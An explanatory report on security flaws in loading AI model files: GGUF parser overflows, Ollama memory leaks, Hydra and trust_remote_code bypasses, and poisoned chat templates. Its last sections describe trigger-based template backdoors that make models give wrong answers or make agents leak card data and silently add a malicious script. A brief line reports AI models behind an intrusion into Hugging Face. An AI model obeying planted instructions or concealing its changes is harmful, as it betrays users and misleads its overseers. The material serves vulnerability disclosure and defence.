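The flaw involved the 8-byte number near the start of a GGUF file that gives the count of metadata entries. The parser handled it like this:

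1. It read the count from the file and set no upper limit.
2. It multiplied the count by 48, the number of bytes each entry takes up in memory, and requested a block of that size.
3. It went through the entries one at a time, storing each in the next 48 bytes, until it had stored as many as the count specified.

Archibald's demonstration file declared about 384 quadrillion entries. At 48 bytes each, they would need 2⁶⁴ + 224 bytes, but a 64-bit integer keeps only the 224. The parser therefore received a 224-byte block, enough for four entries. Its loop still used the original count, so it wrote past the end of the block from the fifth entry onward.

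The file contained only 1,280 entries, so the parser ran out of data before the loop finished and reported a read error. By then it had overwritten about 61,000 bytes of memory that belonged to something else. An attacker could therefore control how much memory was overwritten by choosing where the file ended.

The fix is to check the count before multiplying. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), an anonymous post to a security mailing list, describes how a later version of the parser does this. It divides the largest possible size by the size of an entry, which can't overflow, and compares the count with the result. For 48-byte entries the limit is 384,307,168,202,282,325, and the count in Archibald's file was five higher.

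Databricks reported its findings on 23 January, and llama.cpp's developers merged the fixes on 29 January. Talos contacted the developers the same day and never received a reply, but confirmed that the flaw was gone.

Archibald found five similar mistakes in the same code. In one, the parser added one byte to the length of every string before requesting memory. If a file declared the largest possible length, the sum wrapped around to zero, so the parser got a tiny block and then tried to copy a string of the original length into it. In another, the parser used each metadata type's code as a position in a table of sizes without checking that the table was that long. Talos also reported overflows in the handling of arrays and strings.

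### From overwritten data to running code

The block in this example was on the heap, the region where a program keeps objects that it creates while running. Heap objects often sit next to one another, so writing past the end of one can change its neighbour. Some contain the addresses of functions that the program will call later, and many C++ objects contain the address of a table of their functions. If bytes from a model file replace such an address, the next call that uses it can go to a location the attacker chose.

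A malicious GGUF file gives an attacker control by changing which of the machine's existing instructions run next, even though the format doesn't call for executing anything in the file.

Archibald considered the flaws fairly easy to exploit. An attacker could use the overflow to fill neighbouring memory with their own data or pointers to it, and could influence the heap's layout by choosing the sizes of strings and arrays in the file.

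Modern operating systems make memory errors harder to exploit by loading libraries at unpredictable addresses and usually refusing to execute memory that holds data. An attacker normally has to learn an address, often through another flaw, and then link together pieces of code already in the program. Tokarev and Itach's work illustrates the effort involved. The bugs they used were timing errors, in which llama.cpp kept using memory after freeing it, but the last stage of the attack is much the same. They achieved code execution in an Android app based on llama.cpp's sample code. Against llama.cpp's server, they controlled one pointer about once in 100 attempts, and a complete attack would still have needed a way to discover addresses.

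Archibald's demonstration file caused a crash, as did Talos's. When an advisory about GGUF mentions remote code execution, it often means that the memory corruption could allow it, not that somebody has done it. Users should still patch promptly, since an attacker can work on an exploit for months and needs it to succeed only on some machines.

### The flaws since 2024

The following table lists the main parsing flaws in llama.cpp and Ollama. It draws on the 2024 disclosures, VulDB's *ggerganov llama.cpp gguf_init_from_file missing initialization*, OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025), Debian's *CVE-2026-27940*, OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) and the advisories discussed below. Numbers such as b5662 identify llama.cpp builds.

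| Date | Fault | Possible effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | llama.cpp trusts counts, lengths and type codes | Heap overwrite, code execution | Checks merged on 29 January |
| 2024 | llama.cpp frees a pointer it never set | Crash, perhaps code execution | b2740 |
| June 2025 | A model's vocabulary overflows a buffer in llama.cpp (CVE-2025-49847) | Memory corruption | b5662 |
| July 2025 | A size calculation overflows in llama.cpp (CVE-2025-53630) | Reads and writes outside the heap block | Patched in July |
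| March 2026 | The 2025 fix missed some cases (CVE-2026-27940) | At least 528 attacker-controlled bytes written past a block | b8146 |
| March 2026 | A tensor's size in bytes overflows in llama.cpp (CVE-2026-33298) | Heap overwrite, code execution | b7824 |
| April 2026 | Ollama trusts a tensor's element count (CVE-2026-5757) | Leak of server memory | None at publication |
| May 2026 | Ollama trusts a tensor's declared size (CVE-2026-7482) | Leak of server memory | Version 0.17.1 |
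| September 2026 | A file triggers a failed internal check in llama.cpp (CVE-2026-52131) | Crash | b5693 and earlier affected |

Dates are those of disclosure, which sometimes came after the fix.

The developers repaired the count in 2024, but integer overflows kept turning up elsewhere in the code. llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), the project's advisory for CVE-2026-33298, shows how one can occur despite a check. The parser checked that a tensor's number of elements, but not its size in bytes, fitted in a signed 64-bit integer, whose limit is just under 2⁶³. The advisory's example tensor has slightly more than 2⁶² elements, so it passed. But each element takes 4 bytes, so the tensor needs more than 2⁶⁴ bytes. The size calculation overflowed and returned about 4 megabytes.

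CVE-2026-27940 was in the same function as the overflow of July 2025. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes it as both an integer overflow and a heap overflow. The earlier repair was incomplete, which suggests that developers should route every size calculation through a few checked functions, since patching individual lines depends on somebody finding every unsafe one.

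*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects for building and running language models. Six involved memory corruption while parsing a model, and 28 involved unsafe deserialization, the category that includes pickle. In the paper's example of memory corruption, a GGUF file makes llama.cpp's loader fail to allocate memory for a name, and the loader crashes when it tries to use the missing name.

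The count of six is probably too low. Databricks alone received five CVE numbers for GGUF parsing in 2024, and several other flaws from that year were separate from those five. The comparison with 28 also does not measure how dangerous each kind of file is, because it depends on where researchers looked. But it is consistent with the general picture that weights-only formats remove the easy attack and leave a smaller number of harder ones.

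The anonymous oss-security post lists six unconfirmed weaknesses, including a missing upper limit on GGUF's alignment value that could cause trouble on 32-bit systems. It also says that the C++ parser rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, while the Python reader has no such check. The reporter published these claims on the day of discovery, without any response from the developers, so they are best treated as things to check.

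### Leaking memory without running code

An attacker may be able to do harm without taking control of the program. The two Ollama flaws in the table could expose other people's conversations through an out-of-bounds read, which doesn't modify memory.

*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data security company Cyera, describes how an attacker could exploit CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama. The attacker uploads a GGUF file that declares a much larger tensor than it contains, and asks Ollama to create a model from it. During quantization, Ollama reads past the end of the tensor's data into the rest of the heap, and writes what it reads into the new model file. The attacker then uses Ollama's feature for publishing models to send that file to their own server. The attack takes three requests and no password, and the file may contain users' prompts, system prompts and access keys.

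Ollama's faulty code was in Go, a language that normally checks array positions much as Rust does. According to GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a repost of Cyera's technical findings, Go would ordinarily have stopped the program, but the code bypassed this protection by using a package named `unsafe`. CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) gives the same explanation for CVE-2026-5757: Ollama used the element count from the file to decide how much memory to treat as the tensor, without comparing it with the data it had received.

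The two records may well describe the same mistake. CERT Coordination Center notified Ollama in February 2026, could not reach anyone there, and published in April without a patch. Cyera reports that the fix for CVE-2026-7482 compares element counts with the buffer size before quantization starts, the check CERT Coordination Center had asked for.

Estimates of how many servers were exposed vary widely. Cyera estimates about 300,000 and says that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default. But OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) reports that Ollama's default is to accept connections only from the same machine, though many operators change this. On 4 July 2026, the researchers whose fuzzing study comes next counted 32,723 Ollama servers reachable from the internet. The methods and dates differ, so neither figure is a reliable total, but even the lower one is large.

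### A fuzzing study that found no flaw

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, September 2026) provides the best recent evidence in the parser's favour. The study examined how well llama.cpp and two applications for running models locally, LM Studio and Ollama, keep users' prompts confidential. It included a test of whether a malformed GGUF file could compromise the software while the file was loading.

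They first altered valid files from four model families, changing fields such as tensor dimensions, offsets and allocation sizes. Then they ran the fuzzer AFL++ for 24 hours. It feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. They also turned on two sanitizers, which add checks that report memory errors and undefined behaviour, even when the program doesn't visibly crash.

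In more than 12 million runs of the parser, Ibrahim and colleagues saw no crashes or sanitizer warnings. The parser rejected every malformed file before the software began setting up the model.

The 12 million clean runs are decent evidence that the crude mistakes of January 2024 are gone. A fuzzer working for a day would probably have found a string length that the parser used without checking. But the runs can't establish that no flaws remain, as Ibrahim and colleagues say. They also don't imply a very low probability of failure, because an attacker doesn't pick files at random. The overflow in CVE-2026-33298, for example, depends on several dimensions having the right values together.

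Because the parser rejected every malformed file, the test provides little evidence of how later code handles hostile values that the parser accepts. The vocabulary flaw of June 2025 was in code that uses the metadata, and the Ollama leaks happened during quantization.

The report *Security PoC — llama.cpp GGUF array element-type confusion (heap OOB read)* describes another possible flaw of this kind. A file can declare that a list of tokenizer scores contains 1-byte integers. The code that loads the vocabulary reportedly checks how many scores there are but not their type, and then reads 4 bytes for each one. The reporter submitted this to Huntr and claims only that it can crash the program. Llama.cpp's developers have not publicly confirmed it. If the report is right, a GGUF file could cause an out-of-bounds read even when fuzzing the parser finds no problems.

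### The same safetensors file in two languages

Safetensors-cpp is an independent C++ library for reading safetensors files, so it lacks Rust's protections. Two reports claim it accepts files that Hugging Face's library would reject.

*Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes a 128-byte file with one tensor. The tensor's three dimensions multiply to about 3.7 × 10²⁷, which wraps to 4 in a 64-bit integer. Four 32-bit numbers take 16 bytes, and the file contains 16 bytes of data, so the shape appears to match. Hugging Face's library detected the overflow and returned an error. Safetensors-cpp loaded the file, and its separate validation function also accepted it.

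The out-of-bounds write happened in the reporter's own test program, not in the library. The program allocated 16 bytes and then used the first dimension to decide how many numbers to write. Real applications might do something similar, but the report doesn't name one.

Its suggested fix would make the function return 0 when the multiplication overflows, but 0 is also the size of a legitimate empty tensor. An enormous tensor might then pass as an empty one, as it could in the Rust library before the 2023 audit. Returning a distinct error would avoid this.

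The other report, *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, concerns a newer interface for C programs. Its 75-byte file declares a million numbers but contains only one. The project has a function that detects the mismatch, but only the project's tests call it, not the ordinary loading functions. A program that asks for the tensor gets an address without a length. The project's fuzzer covers only the older interface. The flaw allows reading but not writing, and the reporter found no application that uses the new interface.

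Neither report includes a CVE number or confirmation from the library's developer. Both can be checked because they name the functions at fault and show sanitizer output. For now, they are credible claims about one library and are not evidence against the Rust loader.

### What llama.cpp promises, and what a sandbox adds

llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells users to "always execute untrusted models within a secure, isolated environment", such as a container or a virtual machine. Volunteers maintain the project on a "reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

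The policy is less clear about which flaws count as vulnerabilities. It covers the folders that contain the GGUF parser, but it also states that the topics in its advice on secure use, including untrusted models, are not vulnerabilities. A strict reading could exclude every malicious GGUF file. But the developers published the advisory for CVE-2026-33298 after ngxson's *security* (2026), a January change to narrow the policy's scope, so in practice they still treat parser flaws as vulnerabilities.

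Outside researchers have had mixed experiences reporting flaws to llama.cpp's developers. Tokarev and Itach began reporting flaws in July 2025, and the developers closed several reports without a fix. On 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws they found were still present in the latest build. The flaws they describe in detail mostly concern llama.cpp's server, its Android sample and saved conversation state, so this doesn't measure how quickly the project repairs its GGUF parser. The unfixed flaws are still a good reason not to rely on patches alone.

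A sandbox restricts what the loading program can access. If an attacker uses a GGUF file to take control of llama.cpp inside a virtual machine with no access to the user's documents, the attacker can't read them without breaking out of the virtual machine. Containers use fewer resources but share the host's kernel, so they usually isolate the attacker's code less well once it is running.

A sandbox doesn't protect information inside it. The Ollama attack would have worked in a container, because the prompts and keys were in Ollama's own memory and the attacker sent them out through a normal feature. Measures that help prevent this include requiring a password, blocking outgoing connections and keeping access keys away from the process that loads models. Handling each customer's file in a separate process limits the damage from crashes, and it also helps prevent this kind of leak if that process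 never has anyone else's data in its memory.

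## Can configuration stored beside or inside the weights become code?

A safetensors file leaves out the model's architecture, so a program loading it needs separate information about which architecture to build and how large to make it. That information usually comes from whoever uploaded the weights.

On the Hugging Face Hub, most of a model's configuration is in `config.json`, a file next to the weights in the model's repository. For a Llama model, this file contains the model type (`llama`), the number of layers, the vocabulary size and similar settings. Some libraries put settings in the `__metadata__` field of the safetensors header, which accepts any text. The repository can also include Python files that define the model's architecture if it is too new for the user's library.

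Hugging Face's transformers library normally looks up an architecture name such as `llama` in a fixed list and passes the settings to the matching class as plain numbers and strings. Other libraries have repeated Keras's mistake of letting a name in the file determine which code runs.

### Three libraries that called whatever the metadata named

In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this mistake in three Python libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, a general framework for building models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, which forecasts time series; and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three used Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains.

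Hydra lets researchers change parts of an experiment by editing a configuration file instead of the program. Its `instantiate()` function takes an entry whose `_target_` field normally names a Python class and whose other fields supply the arguments. Hydra imports the class and creates an instance with those arguments. A forecasting library might use this to set the kind of probability distribution each model outputs.

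However, Hydra accepted the name of any callable in `_target_`, not just a class, and called it with the arguments in the entry. Unit 42's test files named `exec` and supplied a string of Python for it to run. This works like the pickle attack, except that Hydra, rather than the GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes, looks up the function and calls it.

| Library | Format of the weights | Where an attacker could put the entry | Fix |
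|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | PyTorch (.nemo) or safetensors (.qnemo) | A settings file in the same archive | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| Uni2TS | safetensors only | config.json | July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| FlexTok | safetensors only | config.json, or `__metadata__` in the safetensors file | June 2025 |

In a .nemo archive, PyTorch's restricted unpickler should have stopped a malicious pickle, but it did not apply to the settings file stored alongside. Uni2TS and FlexTok didn't use pickle, but someone who downloaded only safetensors models could still have run an attacker's code by opening one with either library.

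FlexTok is the clearest case because the whole attack could fit in one valid safetensors file. When a program used FlexTok to load such a file directly, the following happened:

1. The safetensors loader checked the header and returned the metadata as strings.
2. FlexTok decoded the strings into lists and dictionaries, because safetensors metadata can't contain nested values. It used a standard Python function that accepts only literal values and can't run code, although a hostile string can make it crash or use up memory.
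3. FlexTok passed the result to `instantiate()`.
4. Hydra imported whatever `_target_` named and called it.

The attacker's code ran only at the last step. The earlier contrived example of a pickle hidden in `__metadata__` is close to what a published library allowed. The safetensors loader returned text and FlexTok's code determined how it was used, so the format itself did not fail. Removing the metadata field from the format wouldn't have solved the problem, because when FlexTok loaded a model from the Hub, it read the same settings from config.json and passed them to the same function.

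Dividing the blame between Hydra and the libraries is harder. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) points out that an attack requires another program to pass untrusted configuration to Hydra. Only the libraries' developers could know that their configuration came from strangers. But Hydra's documentation warned about code execution only after Unit 42 found the flaws, and a developer could easily have assumed that a function called `instantiate()` just creates objects.

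### Why blocking names failed

Hydra's developers first responded with a blocklist. Before importing anything, Hydra compared the text of `_target_` with a list of dangerous names such as `exec`, and refused any exact match.

The blocklist is easy to evade because one Python function can have many names. When a module imports another module, programs can usually reach the imported one through it. One of NeMo's modules imports `os`, the standard module for working with the operating system, so a name that begins with `nemo` can lead to the function in `os` that runs shell commands. That name isn't on the blocklist, and it would also get past an allowlist that checked only whether names began with `nemo`.

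NVIDIA's fix checks the object as well as its name. NeMo first checks that the name begins with an approved package, which limits what Python will import. It then imports the object and checks whether it belongs to an expected class and which module it really comes from. In the example, the function comes from a system module called `posix`, so NeMo blocks the call. NeMo repeats these checks for every `_target_` in the configuration, including nested ones.

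Salesforce and the FlexTok developers also added allowlists. FlexTok's documentation now warns users to load models only from trusted sources, which is still sensible advice after the fix.

Hydra has taken longer. Its blocklist reached users in version 1.3.4, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-68508* (2026). That August entry treats the behaviour of `instantiate()` as a vulnerability in Hydra itself. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-68508* says that indirect names still get past the list, and Hydra's documentation warns against relying on it as a security boundary.

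They plan to replace it with an allowlist in version 1.4, which was still a release candidate in early December 2026. Hydra's *Target authorization rules* explains that the new version checks a name before importing it, then checks the real identity of the callable it finds. A function returned by an approved function needs its own approval.

The allowlist must also come from the program, not the configuration. Hydra's *Execution whitelist* warns that a configuration could otherwise "authorize its own code". Hydra 1.5 will require an allowlist unless the developer explicitly turns the checks off.

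As with PyTorch's allowlist, whoever wrote the file can call an approved function with any arguments. According to Hydra's *Restricted targets*, Hydra refuses some functions even if a developer adds them to the allowlist. These include `getattr` and, less obviously, Python's method for filling in text templates, whose placeholders can follow an object's attributes to other parts of the program.

### How many models this affects

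In October 2025 Unit 42 found over 100 Python libraries in use by models on the Hub, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Unit 42 reported flaws in three libraries, and many of the others may use Hydra only for configuration that their users write themselves. Still, the count shows how much code handles model settings outside the few large libraries that get regular security reviews.

Models that use the three vulnerable libraries had tens of millions of downloads in total, and more than 700 models on the Hub were in NeMo's format in January 2026. The NeMo flaw appears to date from 2020 or earlier.

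As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files exploiting these flaws, but such files would have been easy to overlook. The Hub didn't flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe, and it didn't make their metadata easy to inspect. Many legitimate users publish modified versions of popular models every day, and an attacker could have done the same with one entry added to the model's settings.

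### Consent to run a repository's code

NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok ran code from configuration by accident. Hugging Face's libraries can also run code from a repository, but by design, so that people can share architectures the libraries don't yet support. In Transformers, the `auto_map` field of config.json specifies which Python files define the model's classes.

Users control this with an option called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. If a model needs its own code, the library stops with an error that shows where to read the code and how to turn the option on. Once the option is on, the uploader's Python files run with the user's permissions.

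The fake Llama model of November 2026 used this route. ThreatRoundup reports that the model's Python files ran before Transformers read any weights. A safer weight format would therefore have made no difference. The code ran only for users who had turned the option on, so this wasn't a failure of the library.

Users who see the error message are expected to review code that few of them can evaluate. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) describes how users trust the platform and its defaults, its maintainers trust contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform for isolation and checks. Each group can easily assume that another has dealt with the risk.

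In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that undermined the protection users should get from leaving the option off. All of them were in the code that handles repositories, and they could affect a model even when its weights were in a valid safetensors file.

### How config.json bypassed the option in Transformers

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, which let a model run outside code with `trust_remote_code` turned off. The security company published its findings on 4 June 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports. The attack combined several ordinary steps:

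1. Transformers set a few standard options from config.json, then copied every remaining field onto its configuration object without checking the names.
2. One such field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, was meant for the library's own use. It selects the code for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate different parts of a text.
3. If the value had the form of a Hub repository's name, Transformers assumed that the repository contained a kernel, a small routine optimised for a particular processor, and downloaded it.
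4. Transformers imported the kernel as a Python package, which ran the code inside.

An attacker therefore only needed to put the name of a second repository in config.json. Nothing along this path checked `trust_remote_code`. The developers had evidently thought about the risk, because Transformers removed the internal field when it saved a configuration and overrode a similar public field when it loaded one. But Transformers didn't remove the internal field when it loaded a configuration, which a stranger might have written.

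The attack worked only if the victim had installed the optional kernels package. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the affected Transformers versions over six months, but only about 1.7 million of kernels in the same period. The smaller number better indicates how many installations were exposed, though kernels is most common on the GPU servers that attackers would most like to reach.

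Hugging Face fixed the flaw within ten days of Pluto Security's report, in version 5.3.0. Transformers now ignores the internal field and a similar one, and it requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel from outside an official Hugging Face collection.

Pluto Security criticises the ban on two field names because it is a denylist, and a future version could add a dangerous field that isn't on it. The criticism is fair, but the new consent check makes up for much of this weakness because it applies where Transformers loads the kernel, whichever field supplied the name.

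Users had little warning that they needed to upgrade. The March release notes mentioned a "security vulnerability" among routine kernel changes, and the public vulnerability record appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, while Pluto Security traces the flaw to version 4.56.0, from August 2025.

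A separate flaw in Transformers 5.2.0 let the file's author, rather than the user, decide whether to run code. It affected LightGlue, a model for matching points between images, whose configuration can make Transformers load a second, nested configuration. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) explains that Transformers took the `trust_remote_code` setting for the nested load from the model's config.json. The attacker's Python files could therefore run even if the user had explicitly turned the option off. Hydra's rule that permission must never come from the configuration would have prevented this.

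### Checks in the wrong place in Diffusers

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. In Diffusers, a pipeline coordinates a model's components, and a repository can supply custom code for it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described three sets of flaws that let such code run without consent. The security company Zafran, where both researchers work, published the findings on 27 July.

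All the flaws had the same cause. Diffusers checked `trust_remote_code` in the function that downloads a repository, but a different part of the library later selected which code to load. An attacker could exploit any difference between the inputs to the two parts.

One difference, CVE-2026-44827, arose when the user didn't ask for a custom pipeline, as most don't. The variable for the pipeline's name then contains `None`, Python's empty value. The download function correctly treated `None` as no custom pipeline, but the loading code inserted it into a filename and looked for `None.py`. If the repository contained that file, Diffusers ran it. The file could also define a working pipeline, so the user would get the expected model and see nothing wrong.

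CVE-2026-45804 was a race condition in Diffusers, which downloaded and checked a repository's configuration, then downloaded the whole repository in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could make Diffusers run malicious code it had not checked. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the requests, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) gives about 0.5.

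An attacker couldn't reliably time the swap to catch a chosen victim in such a short gap, but would have many chances to catch someone on a popular repository. Suppose the repository gets 10,000 new downloads a day, spread evenly, and the attacker briefly swaps in the malicious version once a minute. Each swap affects downloads that began in the previous 0.3 seconds, so the attack reaches 0.5% of downloads, or about 50 a day. It would probably attract attention, because anyone who began a download while the malicious version was in place would see the usual consent error. Users can prevent the attack by requesting a specific commit, a fixed version of the repository, so that both requests return the same files.

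In two of the remaining flaws, tracked as CVE-2026-44513, the user asked for a custom pipeline from a second repository. Diffusers either looked for custom code in the wrong repository's file list or, if the model was already in a local folder, skipped the check. These flaws seem less serious because the user had to name the attacker's repository as a source of code. In the third, Diffusers ran custom components from a local folder without asking, which is more worrying for people who download a repository first and load it later.

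Hugging Face fixed all of these flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released around 1 May 2026, by moving the checks to the point where the library loads code. This is better than patching each difference separately, because any new route to that point has to pass the same check.

Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers that affects users who have turned on `trust_remote_code`. In some cases, Transformers could fetch a newer version of the code than the one current when it read the configuration. It printed a warning but ran the code anyway. The owner of a respected repository, or someone who had taken over the owner's account, could use this to run code that no user had reviewed. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

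### Code written to disk before consent

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (1 September 2026) describes a milder problem in Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. A repository can include a Python file, generate.py, that changes how a model produces text. Transformers copied this file into its local code cache before asking the user for consent. It ran the file only if the user agreed, but left it on disk even if the user refused.

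A Python file does nothing until something runs it, and downloading a model always writes a stranger's files to disk. The main concern is the file's location, because Transformers keeps code in this cache for later use. CERT/CC says that a later load of a trusted model might pick up the attacker's file if programs reuse the cache. It doesn't demonstrate such an attack, so the flaw is best seen as a broken precaution that could help an attacker who finds another mistake. Most other loading functions in Transformers ask for consent before they fetch code.

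On the day of publication there was no patch, and Hugging Face had not sent CERT/CC a statement. CERT/CC advised users not to use the affected function with untrusted repositories, and to inspect or clear the cache periodically.

Hugging Face went further with its datasets library, which once let uploaders include a Python script for loading their data. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* reports that the company first required `trust_remote_code` for these scripts, then removed support for them in July 2025. Without the feature, there is no consent check to bypass. Doing the same for models would be more disruptive, because nobody could use a new architecture in Transformers until the library's developers had added it.

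Even so, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines in July 2026, through two paths in the company's data-processing pipeline. According to Zaban and Shani, the intruder then collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models or datasets.

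## Can a file that parses correctly still do harm?

A parser can confirm that a file follows the rules of its format, but not that its creator meant well. The creator still writes the chat template, chooses every weight and, in some formats, can add bytes that no loader reads. In November 2026 a researcher found attackers using both templates and unread bytes against people who downloaded GGUF models from the Hugging Face Hub.

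### What a chat template does

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that language models continue a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). The chat template therefore has to turn the whole conversation into one sequence before every reply.

In an example from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, a user exchanges greetings with a model and then asks for new shoes. The chat template for Alibaba's Qwen3 models puts a marker and the speaker's role before each message and another marker after it. It then opens the assistant's turn for the model to continue and inserts an empty reasoning block so that the model answers straight away.

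Many templates also describe the tools a model may use, switch reasoning on or off, and handle images. They do this with Jinja's loops and conditions, which pickle lacks. A hostile template could do harm by running code on the user's machine or by changing the text the model reads.

### Templates that run code

In early 2024, llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran templates in Jinja's ordinary engine, which isn't designed for untrusted input. Jinja templates can read the attributes of objects passed to them, so a hostile template could use Python's internal attributes to reach functions that run commands, much as one of the Skops exploits did. NVD's *CVE-2024-34359 Detail* attributes the vulnerability to the lack of a sandbox.

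The package used the template in a GGUF file if the user hadn't chosen a chat format and the package didn't recognise the template as standard. It normally wouldn't recognise a template that an attacker had altered, so it ran the attacker's version. The package ran the template only when the user started a conversation, so loading the model was not enough to trigger the attack. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity and lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as vulnerable.

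Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw by running templates in Jinja's built-in sandbox. The sandbox blocks access to the internal attributes, and a stricter variant also stops templates from modifying the lists and dictionaries they receive.

SGLang's developers later made the same mistake. In April 2026 CERT/CC reported that SGLang's reranking feature, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query, ran templates from GGUF files without a sandbox. An attacker's code could run on the server when somebody used the feature with a malicious model. CERT/CC recommended the stricter sandbox but got no response from the developers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

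llama.cpp has its own template engine, written in C++. The engine offers templates a few basic types, such as numbers, strings and arrays, with no Python objects behind them, so a template has no chain of attributes to follow.

### Templates that add instructions

A sandbox doesn't restrict the text that a template produces, since templates are meant to produce text. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, published in July 2025, describes GGUF templates that insert an attacker's instructions into the conversation. Users don't see these instructions, because the chat window shows only their own messages and the model's replies.

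Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied templates that add instructions only when the user's latest message contains a certain phrase. If T is the original template, m the conversation, t the trigger phrase and p the attacker's instructions, the poisoned template T′ works like this:

```
T′(m) = p followed by T(m)   if the latest user message contains t
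T′(m) = T(m)                 otherwise
```

The instructions go at the start of the text, as a system prompt. Developers normally put their own rules there, and models are trained to give those rules priority. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. Without the trigger phrase, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so testing won't reveal the change unless a tester happens to use the phrase.

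The team tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original and the poisoned template, with and without the trigger. For factual questions, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instructions were to give plausible but wrong answers. In a separate test, a request for references triggered instructions to include a link chosen by the attacker.

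| Average result | Original template, no trigger | Poisoned template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Answers with a visible link to the attacker's address | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with the link in a hidden HTML comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the link in Base64, a text encoding | 0% | 67% |

The trigger alone, or the poisoned template alone, changed accuracy by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were often hard to spot. For example, a model answered medicine instead of the priesthood when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son. The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 80% for links, but this holds only for the visible and hidden links, not the encoded ones.

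A downloaded file can supply a system prompt that asks the model for wrong answers in some conversations without affecting others. This finding is more useful than the model's compliance with the prompt, which is unsurprising. The software that runs the model makes little difference. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average.

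### Poisoned templates in agents

A poisoned template can do more damage when the model controls an agent, a program that lets it use tools such as a browser or a command line. In one demonstration, an agent running Qwen3-14B shopped on a mock site. The trigger was the text "Card Number" and "CVV", which appears on ordinary checkout pages, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that didn't reach the checkout.

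The other demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. When the developer asked the agent to "make it production ready", the agent added a script from the attacker's address to the web application it was building. The script could steal login details from people who opened the application, and the agent didn't mention it when explaining its changes.

The team also ran 3,868 episodes on two benchmarks for agent security. On AgentDojo, the poisoned template got the agent to carry out the attacker's task in 60.9% of triggered episodes with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. In most of the episodes where the attack failed on Qwen, the model's written reasoning dealt only with the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished, so the lower rate doesn't seem to reflect deliberate resistance.

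AgentDojo's defence marks text from emails and web pages so that the model won't treat it as instructions. It made no measurable difference, because the attacker's instructions were in the system prompt. On the other benchmark, Agent Security Bench, a defence that adds warnings to the prompt reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent could no longer complete any of its ordinary tasks.

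### How to check a template

Someone who suspects a template can at least read it, which isn't possible with billions of weights. The simplest check is to compare it with the template the model's original developer published. Any added lines will show up, but so will legitimate changes, such as a company's own system prompt.

Automated checks do not yet help much. Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned GGUF models to the Hub, and its scanners did not flag them. They informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. The team suggests flagging templates that search user messages for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. An attacker could evade this by encoding the phrase or spreading the logic across several parts of the template.

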